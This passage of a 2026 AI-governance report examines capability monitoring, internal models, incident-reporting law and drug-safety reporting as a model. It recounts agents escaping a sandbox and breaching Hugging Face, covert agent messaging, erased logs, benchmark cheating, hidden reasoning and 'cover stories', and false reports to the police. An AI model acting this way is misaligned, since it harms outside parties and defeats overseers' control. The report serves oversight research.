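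The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what the model had gained since K3. The released model is still good at hacking, but Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts, so on this one measure they kept the release from giving criminals a better model than they could already download.

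Such a comparison is more useful to a monitor than either score alone because it isolates the effect of one training choice. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same kind of comparison. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. For those 12 days, the model ran only on servers where the company could see and block misuse. A monitor could also have used that time to warn software maintainers and find out what kinds of hacking requests the hosted version attracted.

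### How long open-weight models take to catch up

A dangerous ability is easier to monitor while only a few companies can offer it. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of its weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175.

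AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the overall gap at about four months, using data from the research groups Epoch AI and METR.

Abilities do not all spread at the same speed. K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index, but in a July test of its hacking by the British and American governments, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A single catch-up date for "AI" would hide this difference, so a monitor should record a date for each dangerous ability. It should also record prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per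 task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

Copying may explain some of the speed. The news site The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If such copying is common, a rise in bans for it would be an early sign that the lag was about to shrink.

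Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A developer that told a monitor when an ability first appeared in-house could therefore have given more than 64 days' notice of K3.1 Pro's general level of ability.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In one of the results already made public, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do, tests of public models will reveal less and less about what the most capable systems can do.

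An internal model has no customers whose health it could harm, and criminals cannot easily reach it unless an employee helps them or someone steals it. The more likely problem is an agent that exceeds its instructions, perhaps with access to the company's code and computers. Mills reports that the newest models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. In October 2026, METR reported that outside reviewers had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. A monitor would want to know when staff began using a model, which systems the model could change, and how much of its work a person or a program checked.

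European rules focus on release. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's capabilities, versions, risks and safeguards before they put the model on the European market. They also commit to lighter checks during development, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the full risk process starts with major deployment decisions, such as an EU release or a significant update.

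The AI Act's preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. So a developer could use a model for months before the AI Office received a full report on it. If the developer never released the model, the office might never receive one.

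California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such models internally.

A summary of an assessment gives a monitor less than the data in the table above, because SB 53 does not require it to include the underlying test scores, the agent hours or a list of the systems a model can change. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it does not cover models trained with less computing power than its threshold, however capable they are. The summaries are also exempt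 from California's public records law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which preceded SB 53, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with independent checks on companies' safety claims. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check the summaries.

Companies share some of this information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers "capabilities of concern", including those related to weapons, hacking and model autonomy. The forum includes Amazon, Google and Meta, which all stayed out of the Paris Declaration. The forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, and no Chinese developer belongs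 to it.

### High scores and practical help

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in biology and chemistry. One might therefore expect models to be able to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers.

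Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often got details of one difficult task wrong, and participants struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped, because with only nine successes the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

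A monitor that had treated biology scores as a direct measure of danger would probably have overstated how much these models helped beginners. But the trial is a poor guide to today's models. It ended in August 2025 and the results appeared six months later, about as long as open-weight models may take to catch up with the models tested. Trials like this are too slow to provide the first warning, but they could help calibrate faster tests, especially if researchers repeated the same design with new models and similar volunteers.

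Test scores should predict real harm better for hacking, because the model can carry out the attack itself rather than rely on a beginner's manual skill. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-defended bank.

### Misleading tests and useful trends

Results from different laboratories can look more comparable than they are. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete attack on a given flaw, while Moonshot wrote its own hacking test. K3 scored about the same on both, with 32.2% on ExploitBench and 33.3% on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test, above the 76.2% that the top US models averaged on ExploitBench, yet Moonshot itself places K3.1 Pro behind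 the best closed models. The best remedy would be for one institute to run the same tasks, with the same settings, on every model.

A harder problem is that models can recognise a test and might then behave well or hide a skill. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

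Real use offers a better check on behaviour than testing. If an agent breaches its limits once in 10,000 tasks during testing and ten times in 10,000 similar tasks in real use, the tests underestimate how often it does so. To check whether a model is deliberately failing at a task, a developer can give it a little extra training on that task. If its score rises sharply after a handful of examples, it probably had the skill already.

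Cheating can also raise a score. In August 2026, K3 escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin notes. Evaluators should therefore keep each test's full log as well as its result.

Moonshot knew to measure hacking, but nobody has thought to test some other abilities. Usage data may provide the first evidence of these. If a fast-growing cluster of conversations shows people succeeding at something that no test covers, a monitor can ask an institute to write a test for it. The warning would come too late to protect the first victims, but the test might be ready in time for the next model.

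Capability scores are worth collecting despite these weaknesses, because a monitor mostly needs to know what is changing, and an imperfect test can measure change as long as its flaws stay roughly the same. AISI keeps 70 of its 96 narrow hacking tasks as a fixed set to compare old and new models. According to its trends report, models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Differences in test settings are unlikely to explain changes that large across separate skills.

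A trend becomes less reliable if the flaws grow, for instance because newer models recognise tests more often. It is also less reliable if the test has too few hard tasks. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks are at expert level, so one task moves the expert score by 12.5 points. Evaluators can add harder tasks and, as with filters, run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A monitor could use four to seven months as its best estimate of the time available to prepare, but it should also have a plan in case it has only two months.

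## Which incidents should be reported, and what should a report contain?

Tests and usage data will miss some harms, and a monitor can learn of those only from incident reports. In 2026 the law required such reports in very few cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, a California official concluded that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state.

### What the law requires

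| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 in the original Act; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
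| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident", as above | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026; older models generally have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
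| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

Like the EU, California requires reports, and has done so for almost a year. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules only on 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The three American states use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four parts apply only after serious harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour,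 and only if the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

These definitions fit the three test cases badly. If a man killed himself after a chatbot had reinforced his delusions for months, his death could count as a reportable incident in the EU, where the definition includes deaths to which an AI system leads indirectly, but the provider would first have to accept the link. His death would not count in the American states, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A fraud wave that cost its victims $900 million would not count there either, because the threshold for losses is $1 billion.

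In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask how to count incidents when one model harms many people slightly, or when the same failure keeps recurring. None of the laws settles this, so a company could treat 10,000 worsened delusions as 10,000 separate events, each too small to report.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it to steal the answers to a test.

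The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and it ran the agents in a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on a task tended to keep looking for another way to get the answer.

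The first warnings came in May, during training. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the notes and began to reply, and the agents came to use Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

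On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory, and on 5 July responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. Incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

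The agents were back online the next day and soon found another flaw that gave them wider access. On 10 July one of them found 14 working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the message board. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

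Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*) and told the public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had informed the police. It did not know which model the attackers were using, but thought it might be an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards broken.

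OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and a day after another alert on its own network. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

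That first account was incomplete. In it, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model". A week later, the company explained that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The first account also did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which appear in the technical report of 26 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for it. They could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff did.

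### What California and the EU learned

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception part of the law's definition of a reportable incident could have applied.

According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill, not deception. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The technical report later showed that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide the cheating from the automatic grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that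 they had tried to fool human reviewers.

The case for a report is therefore stronger than it looked when Snow spoke. It is still not clear, because the event must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and someone has to investigate before they can judge that. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce such information instead of requiring it in advance.

OpenAI did notify the EU, but according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, adds that the office sent both companies requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The request to Anthropic followed a separate case in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations.

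It is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the reporting duty does cover this breach, but warns that it may not cover future ones. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that it is not binding.

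OpenAI seems to have decided for itself which incidents to report. It did not send the AI Office formal reports on two other events, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, independent researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online store of software packages, and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. In the other, agents had turned a German wiki into a message board. Researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A monitor that relied on formal reports to the EU would have known about one of the three events.

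### When it happened, when anyone noticed, and who heard

Anthropic disclosed a different group of control incidents in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In the first, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

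In the second incident, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, at most about two weeks later. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that took two months to notice an incident and two weeks to report it would still be on time. A shorter deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much, though better checks of the model's logs might have.

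In other cases, the company knew about an incident but delayed reporting it. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so through a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A report should therefore state when the event happened, when the company detected it, and when it told those affected. A monitor can then work out how long the company took to detect the event and how long it took to disclose it.

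### The American guidance on control incidents

In mid-October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that under this guidance, a control incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. That would include the takeover of Artifactory on 26 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

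The agencies classify an incident as a control incident if an AI system is the source of the problem, and as a cybersecurity incident if the target is a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face breach was both. The visa applications were only a control incident, because the model used a public form without hacking anything.

An action does not count as a control incident if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads (*prompt injection*). The distinction makes sense because a company would fix the two problems differently, but it is hard to apply in the first days after an incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether a person had directed the agents to attack it, so an early report should describe what happened and leave the cause open.

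The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The guidance also calls on companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, to reconstruct the agent's actions, to find the root cause, and to strengthen controls before restarting the system. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it found the damage to Artifactory.

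None of this is compulsory. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process. Reports made through these American channels go to American agencies, so an international monitor would need a separate agreement to see them.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the AI governance think tank published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

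1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

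The second recommendation would probably have made the biggest difference in 2026, because the worst known control incident happened inside a company before any release. It would also end the argument over whether an evaluation counts.

Independent investigation comes next because METR's work was limited. OpenAI had invited the investigators and could set the terms of their work. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let the tests continue on 27 June.

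Tracing matters most to victims. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but could not name the attacker until OpenAI called. Agents that are stealing credentials may not carry the identifiers that Stein and colleagues proposed. The developer's logs are more dependable, if the developer keeps them and searches them when another company announces a strange attack. OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement on 17 July and took three more days to connect the attack to its own tests.

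Safe harbours are the hardest part of a reporting system to design. Companies have reason to fear that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit, but too much protection would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting an incident quickly. GovAI suggests a pilot, which could show how much more companies disclose when they are protected.

### What public databases collect

Until mandatory reports become common, most of what outsiders know will come from public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. The public can submit cases, and a leaderboard encourages people to submit more. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media. Its definition of an incident is narrower because it requires actual harm to health, infrastructure,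 rights, property, communities or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach shows how such records can go wrong. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for it, so a simple count would treat one event as two. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week later. An AI system wrote both summaries. The later one states that the models breached four other platforms, but OpenAI had described access to four accounts on four services, with read-only access to two of them. Breaking into one customer's account is much less serious than breaking into the platform.

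News reports are also a biased sample. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company, a death or a bizarre story than a chatbot that makes thousands of people slightly more anxious, and they can cover only what somebody reveals. The agents' use of the German wiki was secret until researchers rebuilt its deleted pages, so a database that relied on the press could not have recorded it before then. The number of entries will also rise if reporters become more interested in AI, even if neither harms nor use increase.

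According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems, but nobody has applied any of them to every record. A monitor therefore could not use those labels to tell whether, for example, financial harms were growing faster than physical ones.

Even so, the databases contain information that company logs lack, especially about what happened to people afterwards. Automatic detection also misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operational incidents, so the share could be quite different for psychological harm or fraud. A monitor should use public records to find individual cases and ask companies for the figures needed to estimate how common they are.

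California's mandatory reports will not fill this gap soon. They are confidential, and the state will publish only a yearly summary without names, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

### A model report

The OECD has also produced a common framework for reporting incidents, intended as a benchmark across countries and industries. The framework uses the same harm-based definition as the OECD's monitor. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need technical context, such as what the agent did and what it had permission to do, and organisational context, such as the documented safeguards, later changes to the system and who had the authority to stop it.

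Eight fields would cover most of this. The table fills them in for the Hugging Face breach, and its last column lists what the published accounts leave out.

| Field | What to record | Hugging Face breach | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, instructions and safeguards in force | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model, both with reduced safeguards | Exact versions of the two models |
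| Permissions | What the agent could read, change or buy | Software installation through Artifactory; no direct internet access | Nothing essential |
| Timeline | Start, detection, and notice to those affected | Warnings from May; break-in on 11–13 July; detection on 19 July; notice to Hugging Face on 20 July | When senior managers heard of each warning |
| Logs kept | Which records exist, who holds them and for how long | Over 17,000 events at Hugging Face; the agents' actions and reasoning at OpenAI | The full logs and how long OpenAI will keep them |
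| Harm | Who suffered what, including costs | Code run on 41 workers; theft of credentials, private data and four code repositories | A figure for Hugging Face's losses |
| Exposure | Agents, tasks and hours of the same kind of work | About 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack | Total agent hours, and so the rate of breaches |
| Cause | Technical faults and human decisions | Tasks no model could solve, persistent agents and software flaws | An independent account of why the tests continued in June |
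| Fix | What changed, and who checked it | Research model shut down, systems rebuilt, monitoring extended | Outside confirmation that every fix works |

The evidence for the cause is unusually good. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in. Another developer could act on this immediately by removing impossible tasks from its own tests or watching agents more closely when they get stuck.

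A company can't complete all eight fields on the first day. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the company is still containing the damage and a thorough report afterwards. In the notice, the company could identify the system and its permissions, give the known dates and harm, and confirm that it has preserved its logs. The cause, exposure and fix could follow within weeks. OpenAI's correction about its "pre-release model" shows why a monitor should expect early notices to contain mistakes and make them easy to amend.

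No single organisation could fill in the form for criminal misuse. A bank would know the victims' losses, and the host would know the model version and the suspect account. Each could file its part under a shared case number, which would also prevent the double counting seen in the OECD's records. For psychological harm, the provider should report patterns across users instead of individual cases. If bad responses to users with delusions rose after an update, one report might cover the rise and give the number of people affected and the number who used that version.

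### Near misses and the burden of reports

The strongest evidence for reporting near misses comes from the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but AI has no widely used equivalent.

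If companies reported every near miss, a monitor could receive too many reports to review well. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and a safeguard blocks a forbidden step in one task out of 10,000. That would produce 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official spent two hours on each, one company's reports would keep about 40 people busy full time. Most of the reports would describe safeguards working as intended, so officials could easily miss the few that mattered. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in June, when they investigated an alert and misjudged it.

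METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. A monitor could apply the same idea to near misses. Companies would count every blocked attempt automatically and send the monitor daily totals. They would write an individual report only if an agent got past at least one control or behaved in a way they had not seen before.

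Under that rule, the failed attempt to attack Artifactory on 8 May would probably have been counted in a daily total. The internet access on 26 May, the activity behind the alert of 27 June and the takeover that responders found on 5 July would each have led to a report, so a monitor could have received three reports before the agents entered Hugging Face. The monitor might still have done nothing, since OpenAI had the same facts and restarted its tests. But a senior person would have had to read and sign each report, and the leaders in charge of incident response might then have learned about the message board. Hugging Face might also have received a warning, because the agents had already used its users' exposed credentials in May.

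Reporting near misses could also give companies a reason to detect less, as Stein and colleagues warned of compulsory reporting in general. A monitor should therefore not rank companies by how many reports they file. If a large developer runs millions of agent tasks and reports no near misses, the monitor should ask the developer how it looked for them.

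## How do drug regulators find harms that no trial predicted?

Drug regulators have pooled reports of unexpected harm across borders since 1968. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the programme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Regulators need these reports because, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, trials study a fairly small number of selected people for a short time, and some side effects appear only when a more varied population takes a medicine for longer. If a reaction affects one person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a one in four chance of including at least one case.

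### From a clinic in Belize to Uppsala

Suppose a doctor in Belize sees a 58-year-old man whose skin turned yellow three weeks after he started a new arthritis drug. She suspects liver damage but can't tell whether the drug caused it. Belize has only about 400,000 people, so she may never see a second case.

She sends a report to the national centre, which the health ministry or another authority sets up in each member country. The report needs standard codes for the reaction and the drug, so that analysts can count her patient together with one in Japan who took the same medicine under another brand name. The report then goes to VigiBase, the programme's global database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a self-funded Swedish foundation with around 200 staff, runs the database.

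Countries should send their reports at least every quarter, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. Becoming a full member can take years. Belize became an associate member in 2020 and a full member only in June 2026, and better systems for exchanging data were a key factor, according to PAHO's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026). European Union reports go through a regional database, EudraVigilance, which forwarded 658,743 of them to WHO in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

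VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Removing duplicates left about 39.5 million. If the doctor and the drug's manufacturer both report the man with yellow skin, his case can appear twice, as the Hugging Face breach did in the OECD's records. Software can look for reports that match on drug, reaction, age, sex and other details, but it sometimes merges reports about two different patients or misses a duplicate.

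Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, only 1.6% of the reports come from Africa, while 43.7% come from the Americas. Even a global database can therefore have little chance of detecting a harm that mostly affects Africans.

### What a report contains and who must send it

A valid report needs only a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug, and a reaction or other relevant observation. The current international rules are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. The patient must be "identifiable" but need not be named. Initials, an age or a sex can be enough, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory workers. A fuller report also gives the dose, the dates the patient started and stopped the drug, the outcome, and a written account of what happened.

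The doctor does not have to show that the drug caused the damage, because the guideline counts a spontaneously reported event as a suspected reaction even if the link is unknown. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a death once it suspects that the system caused it. The drug guideline also covers some near misses, such as a pharmacist's mistake that a nurse catches before the patient takes the pill.

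In the United States, reporting most drug reactions is voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for manufacturers. Federal rules in the eCFR require a company to report any serious and unexpected event within 15 calendar days, wherever in the world it happened. "Serious" includes death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" broadly means that the drug's label does not describe the reaction, or describes a milder form of it.

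Who reports drug reactions differs a lot between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers sent 53.4% of reports in the main American drug database and lawyers sent 2.5%, while physicians sent 70.5% of those in Japan's. A reaction that is equally common in both countries could therefore produce very different reports in each.

### Who can see the reports

National centres can search VigiBase and share early concerns with each other informally. Companies and researchers can pay for an extract, but the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* says that extracts leave out the written accounts, medical histories and laboratory tests. Because of data-protection law and agreements among members, extracts also give age groups and regions instead of exact ages and countries.

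The public can see totals by continent, substance and age group on a free website, VigiAccess. These totals cannot show which of two drugs is safer, because the site has no figures on how many people took each one, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiAccess API*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more open. In March 2026 it launched a platform that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, as its old systems did. Those systems handled about six million reports a year and cost about $37 million annually to run, or roughly $6 a report.

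### Finding a pattern without knowing how many people took the drug

Since analysts often lack worldwide figures on use, they compare reports with other reports. This is *disproportionality analysis*. Suppose the arthritis drug has 1,000 reports and all other drugs together have 10,000:

| | Reports of liver damage | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

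Liver damage makes up 4% of the reports about the arthritis drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/1,000) / (100/10,000) = 4.0

The *reporting odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares:

ad/bc = (40 × 9,900) / (960 × 100) ≈ 4.1

The results are close because liver damage is a small part of the reports in both rows.

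Uppsala uses a third measure, the *information component*, which compares the number of reports with the number one would expect if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other. Liver damage accounts for 140 of all 11,000 reports. At that rate, 1,000 reports about the arthritis drug should include about 12.7 cases, and there are 40. The formula adds a half to each number and takes the logarithm to base 2:

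log₂[(40 + 0.5) / (12.7 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.6

Each unit represents a doubling, so 1.6 means about three times as many reports as expected. The added halves barely matter here, but they matter a lot when the numbers are tiny. One report when 0.1 were expected is ten times the expected number. The halves reduce that ratio to 2.5, so a single odd case is less likely to set off an alarm.

Analysts also allow for chance. Panajotovikj and Mestres required at least five reports and a proportional reporting ratio whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1. The arthritis drug's interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.7, so it would pass.

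A ratio of 4.0 does not mean that the drug makes liver damage four times as likely, because the table has no column for people who took the drug and stayed well. The ratio would be 4.0 whether a million people took the drug, which is one report for every 25,000 users, or ten million did, which is one for every 250,000.

The ratio can also change when the danger has not. Suppose a television programme mentions nausea, and 1,000 more people report feeling sick on the arthritis drug. Liver damage then accounts for 40 of 2,000 reports instead of 40 of 1,000, and the ratio drops from 4.0 to 2.0. If instead a scare about a different medicine brings in 300 extra reports of liver damage, the share for other drugs rises to almost 4%, the ratio falls to about 1.0, and the signal disappears.

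COVID-19 vaccines caused one such surge, and they account for 57.8% of all reports in the American vaccine database and 13.9% of those in VigiBase. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded COVID-19 vaccines when they calculated signals.

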